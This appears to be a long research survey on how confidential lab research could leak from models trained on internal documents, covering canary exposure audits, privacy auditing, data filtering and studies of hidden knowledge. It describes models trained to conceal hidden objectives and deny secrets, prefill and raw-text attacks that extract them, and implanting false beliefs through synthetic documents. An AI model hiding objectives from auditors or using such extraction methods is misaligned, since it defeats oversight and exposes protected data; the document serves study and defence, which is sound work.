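Accuracy here means the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly, given the true preceding text. To estimate the score, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets. Each model trained on a random quarter of about two million documents, so about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 didn't. A press release in capital letters scored 0.65. An automatically generated notice about stock options scored under 0.04, because the models that hadn't trained on it had trained on many similar notices. The hardest texts also scored low,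 because even the models that trained on them couldn't learn them.

This score would be falsely reassuring if a lab applied it unchanged to the recipe. Each of the 40 documents would appear to contribute almost nothing, because removing it leaves 39 others that teach the same idea. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with duplicates, whose scores fell as the number of copies rose. The control for an idea has to leave out every document that teaches it, so someone must first find them all. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) starts from the same definition and also allows for how likely a text was beforehand, but it too concerns particular texts.

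A lab can afford to fine-tune a second model without the 40 documents, but it usually can't afford to pretrain a second large model. Comparing against an earlier version of the model, from before it was trained on any internal data, is cheaper but doesn't separate leakage from general improvement. A model trained on thousands of internal experiment logs might suggest the recipe's rule simply because it has become better at machine learning.

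### Ideas that no single document states

Leaving out every training document that states an idea may not stop a model from revealing it, because a model can sometimes infer a fact from documents that only hint at it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out of context" means that the evidence appeared only during training, not in the model's input when someone asks the question.

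In its clearest experiment, "Connecting the Dots" (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of distance and direction between well-known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". Each place stood for a real city and had about 5,000 statements. City 50337 was Paris, but none of its statements named Paris, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km away from it. When asked which city each place was, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average across the five. It could also use what it had inferred: given a choice between a city's local food and foods from neighbouring countries, it put 57% of its probability on the local food.

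Treutlein and colleagues guarded against lucky guesses by also asking about the wrong names. A model that tends to answer "Paris" whatever the code number will score equally well on the real question and the comparison, so the two scores cancel out. This check partly replaces a control model, which would require a second training run.

Their other tasks had mixed results:

- After training on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, GPT-3.5 could write out the definitions of most of them. It struggled with the more complex ones, and when it had to apply one function to the result of another it beat the comparison by only 6%. In a further experiment with a different set of functions, it also did well on unusual constants such as *x* + 883.
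- When the training data gave no name to the thing the model had to infer, GPT-3.5 did better than chance but poorly overall.
- In a task with biased coins, telling a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The researchers could still sort 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models correctly by the probabilities they gave.

GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in its input than it did after training, although they did not let it reason in writing before answering. This suggests that the model formed the inference during training, rather than recalling the examples and working out the answer when asked.

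A lab could delete every sentence about the recipe's rule of switching data when held-out scores stall and still leave evidence of it in its logs. If each log records the scores and when the data changed, the logs contain enough information to infer the rule. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 would manage anything so complex outside a purpose-built dataset. Those models are now several generations old, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they tried both, so the doubt may not hold for current models. But a lab's logs also record hundreds of other things, and a model would have to pick out this pattern without any code name to attach it to.

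### Facts that models learn from documents and then use

Models can learn a fact stated in documents and use it in tasks that look nothing like those documents. The evidence comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers have a language model write thousands of news articles, textbook passages and papers that treat an invented fact as true, then fine-tune another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught 24 false facts this way, one at a time, to Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they trained the model on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

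Researchers trained a model on documents containing false facts, one of which was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the real figure is 350°F). They then asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these requests mentions the baking temperature, but the answer to each depends on it. The model's code and recipes usually matched the documents, except on the most absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They still mostly matched when the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles.

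Knowledge from training also withstands argument better than knowledge from a prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared models trained on 10,000 documents per fact with models trained to accept facts that appear in their input. The second group gave way more easily under argument over several turns. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more cautious about implanting beliefs through training, noting that the method sometimes fails and that a model may only be playing a role. Whether a model believes the content matters to anyone studying honesty, but much less to a lab guarding a secret, since a model that is only playing a role still reveals the content.

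Slocum and colleagues tag each synthetic document and add web pages to the training data because, without both steps, the model brings up the implanted fact in reply to unrelated questions. A lab that fine-tuned a model only on one project's documents might likewise find that it mentions the project to an engineer who asked about something else.

### Getting at what a model won't say

A lab will probably train its internal model not to discuss restricted projects. Several groups have studied how well such training holds up by giving a model something to hide and asking investigators to find it.

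The best known of these exercises is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a model on invented documents about flaws in the scoring systems that developers use to reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited other flaws that it had only read about. Four teams investigated it without knowing what it had learned, and three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, which is roughly the position of an employee without clearance or a member of the public.

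A larger study the following year makes the outsider's position look better. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to some country. Some models learned the behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and others from 3,000 example conversations showing it. All were then trained further not to confess. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each one at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

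With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best tool had the target continue many varied pieces of raw text, written by a second model, outside the chat format. This raised the overall success rate to 58.0%. For models that had learned from documents, the rate was 86.6%, or 82.6% when the training against confession was stronger. The gains were modest for models that had learned from examples. Tools that inspect a model's internal computations helped less, and some made the investigator worse.

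A lab's internal corpus is mostly documents, so the 86.6% figure should concern the lab. But the figure may overstate the risk for several reasons. The investigator knew there was something to find and had ten tries at naming it. Behaviours like flattery show up in ordinary replies, whereas a rule for scheduling data shows up only if somebody asks about schedules. Each model was also trained on 40,000 documents about its one secret. Chat products don't usually let users make the model continue raw text, although someone who has stolen the weights can do so freely.

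*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) studied models that use a piece of knowledge but deny having it. One was trained on 500 questions and answers that made sense only if the user was a woman (or, in another version, a man) but never stated this. Another was trained on 300 conversations in which it gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that never appeared in the training data. A third received a coded instruction in its input, followed it, and refused to reveal it. The paper's most effective attack was to write the start of the model's reply, for instance "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. A separate, smaller model then guessed the secret from the output.

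The attack succeeded over 90% of the time for the user's gender and for the coded instruction. But the coded instruction was in the model's input, so recovering it is little evidence of what leaks from training, and guessing between two genders would be right 50% of the time. The attack mostly failed on the secret word, which is the closest of the three to a piece of research because the model learned it in training and there are thousands of possible words. It did notably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language, probably because training had suppressed only the English word. Similarly, if a lab trained its model never to mention the recipe's code name, the model could still reveal a paraphrase of it.

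### Forty documents against forty thousand

The experiments that taught models facts they could use had far more material per fact than the recipe would.

| Study | What the model learned | Training examples for each secret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treutlein and colleagues | Which city a code name stands for | About 5,000 | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Slocum and colleagues | A false fact | 500 to 40,000 | Typically took hold between 2,000 and 10,000 |
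| Sheshadri and colleagues | A hidden behaviour, from documents | 40,000 | Best tool found it in up to 86.6% of runs |
| Cywiński and colleagues | The user's gender | 500 | Over 90% correct, against 50% for guessing |
| Cywiński and colleagues | A secret word | 300 | Best attack mostly failed |

The variety of the documents affects what a model learns, as does their number. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents each time but varied how many different prompts were used to generate them. When every document paraphrased the same description, the model still answered direct questions in line with the documents, but was much less likely to use the fact in indirect tasks such as writing code for an oven. A lab whose 40 documents all repeat one paragraph from a design document might therefore get a model that can describe the recipe when asked but does not apply it in other tasks.

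The order in which documents present information can also limit what a model learns. Treutlein and colleagues mention the "Reversal Curse", an earlier finding that a model trained on a relationship in one direction often can't use it in the other. If internal documents always give a project's code name and then describe the method, a user who enters the code name may get the method, but describing the method may not reveal the project. This gives some protection against outsiders, who don't know the code names. It doesn't help if the documents also discuss the underlying problem in general terms, as documents that argue about an idea tend to.

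The comparison with false facts may make the recipe look safer than it is. Slocum and colleagues mostly taught the model things that contradicted its earlier training, and how plausible a fact was to the model beforehand was a good predictor of how well the model learned it. The recipe's idea sounds sensible and contradicts nothing the model has learned. For plausible facts, they could also use substantially fewer different documents and train on each one more often, with little loss. Even so, 2,000 documents is 50 times what the lab has, and the smallest set they tried was 500.

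The control is also more important when the facts are plausible. Some of Slocum and colleagues' invented facts concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. The untrained model often gave answers that fitted these facts, because the true events were surprising and the false versions seemed more likely. Testing only the trained model would therefore have overstated the documents' effect. Similarly, if a rival gets the recipe's rule from a lab's model, the reply alone doesn't show whether the rule is a leaked secret or a reasonable guess.

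### How the recipe might come out

In the simplest kind of disclosure, someone asks how to schedule training data and the model explains, in its own words, that it's better to wait for progress to stall. The measure above applies directly, but the grader still has to decide what counts as stating the idea. "Watch your validation scores and adjust the data" is close, but most practitioners would say it without knowing the recipe. Someone who knows the recipe has to write the grader a standard that separates it from common advice.

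A model could also use the idea without stating it. For example, an engineer might ask for a training script and get one that includes a small held-out problem set, a minimum improvement and a counter for how many checks in a row have fallen short, with no explanation. This is the smart-oven test applied to research, and the results of that test suggest that models can use facts this way if they have learned them well. To measure how often this happens, the lab has both models write the same hundred scripts and counts how many contain the mechanism. A filter that searches for the recipe's name or description would let all of these scripts through. The engineer may learn the method without noticing, and so may anyone who later reads the code.

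The model reveals the failed alternative in a different way, by recommending it less often than a control model does. Suppose the control recommends switching at fixed points in 50 replies out of 100 and the trained model does so in 5. An attentive rival could infer that the lab probably tried fixed points and was unhappy with the results. The rival would need many replies and a decent control, which could be a public model.

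The model might also learn the wrong lesson from the failure. The corpus contains enthusiastic plans from before the large runs went wrong, but only a few documents that record what happened afterwards. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that when training documents conflict, models tend to adopt the more frequent claim. In their own tests, a source's apparent credibility made little difference. If the plans outnumber the post-mortems, the model could confidently recommend the abandoned method. That would still disclose something about the lab's research, though a rival who acted on it would be worse off.

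If a model talks freely about learning rates and data cleaning but declines every question about the order of training data, its refusals can show a rival which topic to investigate. The closest evidence concerns secrets placed in a model's input. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word and had them write a story without mentioning it. All seven models leaked it through theme and imagery, at rates of up to 79%. When told to avoid anything associated with the word, most of them overcorrected, so someone guessing the word from the story did worse than chance. Guessers who knew to look for avoidance regained some accuracy. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless replies carry some information about it. An attacking model trained to exploit this leakage recovered whole Social Security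 numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

These results probably overstate how much a model would reveal about something it read in training, because a secret in the input stays in the model's context for the whole conversation. Evidence on whether larger models are worse at hiding things is mixed. *Can You Keep a Secret?* found no leakage in models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and a great deal in models of 12 billion and up. *Seamless Deception* (2026), which trains a classifier to detect from unrelated short stories whether a model is concealing knowledge, says in its subtitle that larger models are better concealers. The two papers use different tests, and an internal research model would be far larger than most models academics can afford to train.

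A lab can make refusals less informative by having the model decline a much wider range of questions. A research model that won't discuss training data at all reveals little, but it would be less useful to the lab's own researchers.

### Do ideas leak more easily than text?

Ideas seem easier to leak than exact wording, partly because they are short. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that short insights are hard to guard among people, and a model can reveal one without getting 60 tokens right in a row. However, a short idea is also easier to guess. If a control model suggests the recipe's rule in one reply out of ten, hearing it from the lab's model isn't very surprising. The rival still gains confirmation. It may already have had ten candidate methods in mind, and the lab's model shows which one a well-funded competitor chose after paying for the large runs.

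The second reason to expect ideas to leak more easily than text is repetition. Few of the 40 documents contain the file, but many discuss the idea, each in different words, and such variety made facts usable in Slocum and colleagues' tests. Taken at face value, however, the published results suggest that text leaks more easily. In the StarCoder2 experiments, the largest model completed 54% of passages that occurred three times in its fine-tuning data, whereas the false facts typically needed thousands of documents. These results aren't directly comparable, because the StarCoder2 model was given the 100 tokens before each passage, while the false facts contradicted what the model had already learned. The comparison therefore doesn't show that text leaks more easily, but it does remove the main experimental reason for believing that ideas do.

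The third reason, that leaked ideas are hard to detect, is strong. A lab can compare a model's replies with its internal corpus and block long matches, but this misses paraphrases and scripts that use an idea without mentioning it. Bhatt and colleagues point out that filters of this general kind also can't detect whether a reply to a particular person draws on documents that person isn't allowed to read. These gaps in detection make leaked ideas harder to stop, but not more frequent.

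Finally, the rival has to recognize that the idea was leaked. A long exact match proves a leak, but an idea in the model's own words looks the same as one the model invented. The rival could try the idea on a small model, but this recipe would show little benefit there, since fixed points worked well enough at that scale. The lab can tell a leak from an invention more easily than the rival because it can train a proper control.

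None of these experiments used real unpublished research. The secrets were false facts, code-named cities, single words and planted quirks, usually one per model. An internal corpus holds thousands of ideas, some half-finished and some contradicting each other. The experiments also did not test whether a model reveals negative results, whether an idea carries over when the lab distils the internal model into a public one, or what happens with around 40 documents. A lab could test the last of these fairly cheaply by choosing a finished project, fine-tuning one model with the project's documents and one without, and having researchers from other teams question both without knowing which was which. An academic group could do the same with its own notes for a paper, before the paper is published and public models can learn the idea from it.

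## Planted test strings and the exposure score

Anyone testing a model for the staged-training recipe has to know the recipe and allow for the chance that the model would have guessed parts of it without having been trained on it. A lab can avoid both problems by planting an invented string or fact, called a canary, in the training data and testing for that instead. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) set out the standard way to run and score this test in *The Secret Sharer*.

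### Running an audit

The lab first chooses a format, which is a fixed piece of text with a gap, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. It then fills the gap at random. A model that never saw the result should not systematically favour it over the other 999,999,999 possibilities, so the random draw largely removes the need for a control model trained without it. The lab makes many of these strings, called canaries, and puts some in the training data once, some ten times and some a hundred times, to learn how many repetitions it takes for a model to retain one. Then it trains a model exactly as it will train the real one. Carlini and colleagues compared two sets of training settings that gave nearly the same accuracy, and found that one led to much stronger memorization, which let them extract a canary that occurred nine times.

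After training, the lab works out how probable the model finds each candidate, meaning each way of filling the gap, and lists the candidates from most to least probable. A canary's position in the list is its rank, and its score is

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

Nine digits give a billion candidates, and log₂ of a billion is 29.9. A canary at rank 1 therefore has an exposure of 29.9 bits, the highest possible. At rank 1,000 it has 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits. A canary the model never saw will on average rank around 500 million, which gives 1 bit.

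The score uses a canary's rank because the raw probability of a sentence mostly depends on how ordinary the sentence is. Any decent model of English assigns a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if it trained on the second phrase and never on the first. Ranking removes that effect by comparing a canary only with other fillings of the same gap.

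Scoring a billion candidates is feasible with a small model, but a 16-digit card number has ten million times as many possible values. Carlini and colleagues give two ways to estimate the canary's rank. The simpler is to score a random sample of candidates and measure what fraction get at least as high a probability as the canary. If 20 out of a million do, the exposure is about log₂(50,000), or 15.6 bits. If none do, the lab knows only that the exposure is probably above 18 bits.

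For strongly memorized canaries, *The Secret Sharer* estimates exposure by fitting a smooth curve to the scores of sampled candidates and calculating what fraction of the curve lies beyond the canary. In the paper's nine-digit experiment, the curve closely matched the real scores. The estimate can exceed the true maximum exposure, which is useful because it separates a canary that barely ranks first from one that is far ahead.

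### What a score means for extraction

Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the list. At 19.9 bits, the attacker has 1,000 candidates to try, which is easy for passwords but impractical for training configurations.

Even a canary at rank 1 may never appear in an ordinary reply. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the canary 281265017 ranked first out of a billion candidates, but the model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit. A user who typed "The random number is" and took the most likely digit each time would have got the first digit wrong. To find the canary, Carlini and colleagues wrote a search program that keeps a list of partial strings and always extends the most probable one. It needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Across many models with a candidate space of about a billion, this search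 always found the canary when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

A lab could also score a real secret this way. Suppose each of the three unusual settings in the recipe's file has 50 plausible values. That makes 125,000 combinations and a maximum exposure of 16.9 bits. In the earlier example, the model gave each true value a probability of 0.3 and a conventional value a higher one. If it spreads the remaining probability thinly over the other 48 values, the true combination ranks eighth, behind the seven that replace one or more true values with conventional ones. Its exposure is 13.9 bits, although the file wouldn't count as memorized under the standard single-attempt test.

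But the recipe's settings were not chosen at random, so a model that had only read public papers might also rank them highly. This version of the test therefore needs a control model.

### What the first audits found

Carlini and colleagues used models that were tiny by today's standards. One had about 600,000 weights and was trained on 5 megabytes of financial news, to which they had added a single sentence containing a social security number. The model was too small to store all its training data, but when given the first few digits of the number, it completed the rest.

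In another run, exposure peaked when the model stopped improving on text it hadn't seen and didn't rise with further training, so training for too long wasn't the cause. Several standard methods for preventing a model from fitting its training data too closely made no measurable difference to the canary's exposure. A lab therefore can't assume that a well-trained model won't reveal its training data.

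They also looked for secrets that nobody had planted. The emails of the collapsed energy company Enron, which a US regulator published, include card and social security numbers. The search program recovered three of the ten numbers tested from models trained on individual employees' emails.

Their largest audit covered Smart Compose, Google's feature for completing sentences in emails, whose model was trained on the emails of millions of people. The canaries were strings of five or seven random words, with the middle one or three words as the secret. When a canary appeared about once in a billion training sequences, there was no sign that the model had memorized it. With 10,000 copies, exposure reached only about 10 bits, meaning roughly one candidate in a thousand scored as well as the canary. This was far too low to extract the canary, and the results helped Google decide what limits to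 place on training.

This result is a poor guide to a lab's internal corpus. Ten thousand copies in a billion sequences is one in 100,000. If a lab fine-tunes a model on a million internal documents, the 40 about the recipe make up one in 25,000, four times that share. Modern models are also much larger than Smart Compose.

### Audits with one training run

Audits can also check a formal privacy guarantee. In differential privacy, a number called ε limits how much any one training example can change the trained model. A mathematical proof gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit tries to establish a lower bound. If the audit's lower bound is higher than the proven upper bound, the proof or the code contains a mistake.

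Estimating that figure used to take hundreds of training runs, which isn't feasible for a large model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced the number to one. The auditor prepares, say, 1,000 canaries and flips a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, the auditor scores all the canaries and uses the scores to guess which ones were included. The canaries left out serve as the comparison, so the auditor doesn't need a second model.

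If the training satisfies a limit of ε, the probability that each guess is right is at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), apart from a small correction. This is 73% when ε is 1 and 98% when ε is 4. An auditor who gets 800 of 1,000 guesses right can conclude, with 95% confidence, that ε is at least about 1.2. In a test on an image classifier with a proven limit of 4, Steinke and colleagues could show that ε was at least 1.8. The gap might mean that the proven limit is higher than it needs to be or that the audit is too weak, and the audit alone isn't enough to tell which.

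In a one-run audit, interference between canaries weakens the test. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) proposes a way to choose canaries that interfere less with one another. Even with this method, one-run audits remain weaker than audits that use many runs.

A lab that has already trained its model can use canaries that are in the training data by accident. *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses random strings that occur naturally in the data, such as cryptographic hashes, SSH keys (used to log in to servers) and shortened web links. Anyone can generate more strings of the same kind for comparison. Hashes are especially convenient for a lab because version-control systems label every code change with one, so an internal corpus probably contains thousands. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) also covers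 models that have finished training.

### Canaries that models retain more easily

Model developers have often reported that their models memorize little, but outside researchers have repeatedly extracted training data from similar models. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traces this disagreement to the choice of canaries, the test strings planted in training data. Developers used random tokens as canaries, while the outside researchers extracted whatever was easiest to extract.

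Panda and colleagues built canaries from an ordinary passage followed by one token that is very rare in the training data, or that the model finds very unlikely at that point. Using a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unplanted canaries, they identified 49.6% of the planted ones on a small Qwen model, compared with 4.2% for the earlier kind of canary. They needed only 1,000 canaries in a dataset of 36 million tokens. With the same approach, they showed that ε was at least about 1 for a language model whose ε was proven to be at most 4. They believe this was the first useful audit of a language model under such restricted access.

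Random noise is a poor choice for another reason. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, had a language model write the canaries, sampling so that it often chose unlikely words. These canaries resemble real text but are odd enough to stand out. They planted 3,000 of them in the Enron emails, held back another 3,000, and fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the emails.

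The strangest text was the easiest to identify as training data. But for completing a canary's last ten tokens from its first 50, moderately odd text worked better than random tokens or any other type tested. Models with more adjustable weights were better at memorizing the more random strings.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses more realistic canaries, 800 email addresses and phone numbers placed in ordinary sentences. It repeats them at six different rates to make 8,450 training examples and holds back similar records for comparison.

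Mitchell and colleagues also ran a test relevant to labs that plan to distil an internal model into a public one. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a fresh copy of the original Gemma on those emails, and tested the copy for the canaries. They could tell from the copy which canaries had been in the first model's training data, and the copy could complete some of them, though the signal was much weaker than in the first model. Both models started from the same weights, so a public model with different starting weights might inherit less.

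### How the audit's design changes the score

In the OpenAI study *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues held the canaries fixed and varied the conditions around them. Most of their experiments used four-digit codes, for which the maximum exposure is 13.3 bits. They fine-tuned models on pairs of inputs and replies, training them only to produce the replies.

Exposure depended most on whether the training input contained the code the model had to output. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' questions and to end each canary reply with a reference code. When the input also contained the code, the model learned to copy it, and median exposure measured with the code hidden was below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances of each canary. When the code was blanked out of the training input, the model had to learn which code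 went with which customer, and median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

A lab can present the same configuration file in either way. In a transcript where an agent opens the file, edits a line and repeats the rest, the values are in the input before the agent writes them, but a training example that asks for the file by name and gives it as the answer doesn't include them in the input. On this evidence, the second kind of example carries much more risk, and an audit using the first kind would miss that risk. Training on plain documents probably resembles the second kind, since the model has to predict each value the first time it appears.

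The score also depended on how often other canaries were repeated. When Schwarzschild and colleagues planted every canary four times in GPT-OSS-20B's training data, median exposure was 3.4 bits. When they added other canaries that were repeated more often, the ones that appeared four times reached the maximum.

Timing also affected exposure, and the direction of the effect depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. The table gives median exposure for canaries that appeared eight times.

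| Where the canaries appeared | Constant learning rate | Learning rate that falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.7 bits | 8.8 bits |
| Middle fifth | 8.7 bits | 8.2 bits |
| Last fifth | 13.3 bits | 1.3 bits |

A lab could therefore get almost any score for the same string by choosing where to put it. It should plant canaries in the same kinds of documents as the secrets they stand for, repeat them as often, and introduce them at the same points in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues also recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden, and replaced by a different one, to distinguish copying from recall.

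### How much a clean audit shows

Suppose a lab plants 100 canaries and recovers none. If the canaries behave independently, the true recovery rate for that kind of canary under those queries is probably below about 3%. Different prompts might still recover more, and the model might retain more of text unlike the canaries. When Rabin and colleagues tried six styles of prompt on real secrets in OLMo's training data, the disclosure rate varied with the style. Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise warn that other queries might recover a code that theirs did not.

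Exposure is more sensitive than recovery because it can detect when a model gives a canary a slightly higher probability than similar strings, even if the model never writes the canary out. A low exposure score suggests that the model hasn't memorized that canary, but it sets no upper limit on leakage. Mitchell and colleagues call a low result in this kind of audit a "necessary but often insufficient" condition for considering a model private. A bad result is much more informative, because a recovered canary shows that the model can leak its training data.

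### Planting an invented finding

For a lab, the main objection to all of this is that a research idea is very different from a random string. Carlini and colleagues deliberately chose random strings because they were studying memorization that doesn't help the model do its job, and they remark that memorizing phrases that do help might even be desirable. Learning the idea behind the staged-training recipe does help, because it makes 40 documents easier to predict, and the lab trains the model to learn such things. A method that keeps the model from retaining rare strings could pass every canary test and still let the model learn the idea.

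It is unclear whether models retain ideas more or less easily than random strings. The OpenAI team consider codes a reasonable stand-in for things like social security numbers, but say it would be a bigger leap to assume that abstract facts about a person behave the same way. A code can reach maximum exposure after a handful of appearances, while Slocum and colleagues' false facts typically needed thousands of documents. A plausible research idea would probably need fewer documents than those false facts did.

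A lab could instead plant an invented finding of the form "lowering setting A during phase B of training improves ability C". Choosing from 16 settings, 8 phases and 8 abilities gives 1,024 possible findings and a maximum exposure of 10 bits. The lab draws one at random and writes 40 documents about it, in varied wording, as though researchers had discovered it and argued over it. After training, the lab asks questions that none of the documents contain and ranks the planted finding against the other 1,023. With a model that had never read the documents, the planted finding would rank first about once in 1,024 tries. The lab should also ask open questions, such as how to improve ability C, and count how often the planted answer comes up, because this is closer to how the real recipe would leak.

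Slocum and colleagues' experiments show that the writing and training steps are feasible, though their aim was to change what a model treats as true. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) also plants realistic documents, but to find out whether an AI service trains on files its users upload. The auditor uploads documents that contain a hidden marker but don't teach the model a technique. The auditor then asks questions about them and rates the answers with a consistent bias whenever the marker is present. If the service trains on those interactions, the bias should show up in the model's behaviour.

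A planted finding is false, and the model may act on it, as Slocum and colleagues' models did with the invented oven temperature. A research agent that had learned a false result about training could use it in a real training script, and the lab might waste weeks of computing before anyone noticed. The invented documents could also mislead the lab's researchers if they are stored in the shared archive as well as in the training copy.

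The lab could choose a harmless finding, such as one about a software tool that nobody uses any more. A finding unrelated to the rest of the corpus may not be a fair test, though, because the recipe is closely tied to the lab's other work. A plausible finding about current methods would be a better test, but it would also do the most damage if the model used it.

It is safer to fine-tune a second model with the same settings, plant the findings only in that model, and never use it for research. Mitchell and colleagues accept this where a lab can afford it, but they prefer to plant canaries in the final model's own training run, so that the audit measures the model the lab will use. The second model will also have trained on the real corpus, so the lab has to guard it as carefully as the first or delete it when the audit ends.

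## Removing secrets from internal documents before training

Canary tests measure what a model has retained after training. A lab can also remove secrets from its internal documents before training. How well this works depends mostly on whether software can find the secrets in the text.

Credentials, such as passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to other services, are the easiest to find because most follow a fixed format. Names, project code names and performance figures vary more, but software that labels the words in a sentence can find many of them. Techniques are much harder to find because they have no fixed form. A method like the staged-training recipe is spread through code, logs and arguments between researchers, and a sentence that reveals it may contain only ordinary words.

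### Scanning for credentials and removing duplicates

A cleaning pipeline can start with a secret scanner, a program that searches every file for strings that look like credentials. It can detect some keys by a known prefix and others because they are long and random, but it can easily miss a password made of ordinary words.

Credentials and personal details end up in code, and models learn them from it. In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) designed prompts to draw out personal details, medical records, passwords and private keys from Codex, the OpenAI model then behind the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. They checked the replies against public code on GitHub and then by hand, and found that 43 prompts, about 8% of the total, produced leaks. Unlike other secrets, credentials can be changed. If the lab cancels every old key before anyone uses the model, any key the model has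 memorized will no longer work.

The next step is to remove duplicates. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) compared two models of 1.5 billion parameters. One was trained on a large collection of web pages, and the other on the same pages with exact repeats of at least 50 tokens removed. In a million samples from each, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character passages of its training data, and the second reproduced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Across several models, a passage with ten copies in the training data was generated roughly 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Removing the repeats doesn't make a model worse at predicting text, so this defence has little downside.

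The benefit of removing duplicates may be smaller for a lab that fine-tunes a model. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on court cases, company emails and reviews of clinics. Personal details that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often, a much gentler rise than Kandpal and colleagues found, and some details leaked after occurring only once. But in the StarCoder2 experiments, which also involved fine-tuning, recall rose steeply between one copy and two. These results suggest that removing duplicates helps, but how much depends on the text.

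Deduplication does nothing about a secret that occurs once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that it isn't enough to protect things like bank passwords and medical records. Kandpal and colleagues looked only at exact copies. If three engineers paste the recipe's file into their notes and each changes a few values, a program looking for long identical passages could keep all three. Some developers also remove near-duplicates, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes. That would catch the three files, but not three researchers' explanations of the same idea in different words.

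### Sorting documents by sensitivity

The lab then has to decide which documents are too sensitive to train on. It could begin with its existing permissions and leave out everything that only some employees can open. This takes little work, but it misses extracts from those documents that people have pasted into open channels. To find those, the lab needs a classifier, a smaller model that reads each document and estimates how likely it is to discuss a restricted method.

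Two numbers describe a classifier's mistakes. Recall is the share of restricted documents that it catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags by mistake. Suppose an internal corpus has a million documents, of which 5,000 are restricted, including the 40 about the recipe. A lower threshold for flagging catches more of them and also flags more harmless ones:

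| Recall | False-positive rate | Restricted documents missed | Harmless documents flagged | Chance of catching all 40 recipe documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 500 | 9,950 | 1.5% |
| 95% | 2% | 250 | 19,900 | 13% |
| 99% | 10% | 50 | 99,500 | 67% |

The last column is the recall raised to the 40th power, which assumes that the classifier's misses are independent. They probably aren't, because a classifier trained on design documents might miss nearly every uncommented code file that implements the same method.

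In the middle row, four-fifths of the documents the classifier flags are harmless, because harmless documents far outnumber restricted ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites a real filter with the same problem. It caught 98% of its target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets, so it removed over 8% of the training data. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 5%. On the invented corpus, where restricted documents are rarer, the same filter would flag around 50,000 harmless documents along with 4,900 restricted ones.

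Checking the result by hand is harder than it sounds. With the middle row's settings, about 975,000 documents pass the filter and 250 of them are restricted. If a researcher with clearance reads 1,000 at random, there is a 77% chance that none of the 250 is among them. A clean sample of that size rules out more than about 2,900 missed documents, and nothing smaller. The lab would learn more by reading documents that scored just below the threshold, or by setting aside a few hundred known restricted documents and counting how many the classifier catches. (Known documents are probably the easy ones, so this count will flatter the classifier.)

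### Deleting, masking or rewriting

Once the lab has found a sensitive passage, it can delete the whole document, replace the sensitive words with a placeholder, or have a model rewrite the text without them. Lukas and colleagues tested replacement. They used software to tag and mask 21 kinds of detail, such as names and places, in court cases, then fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on the masked text.

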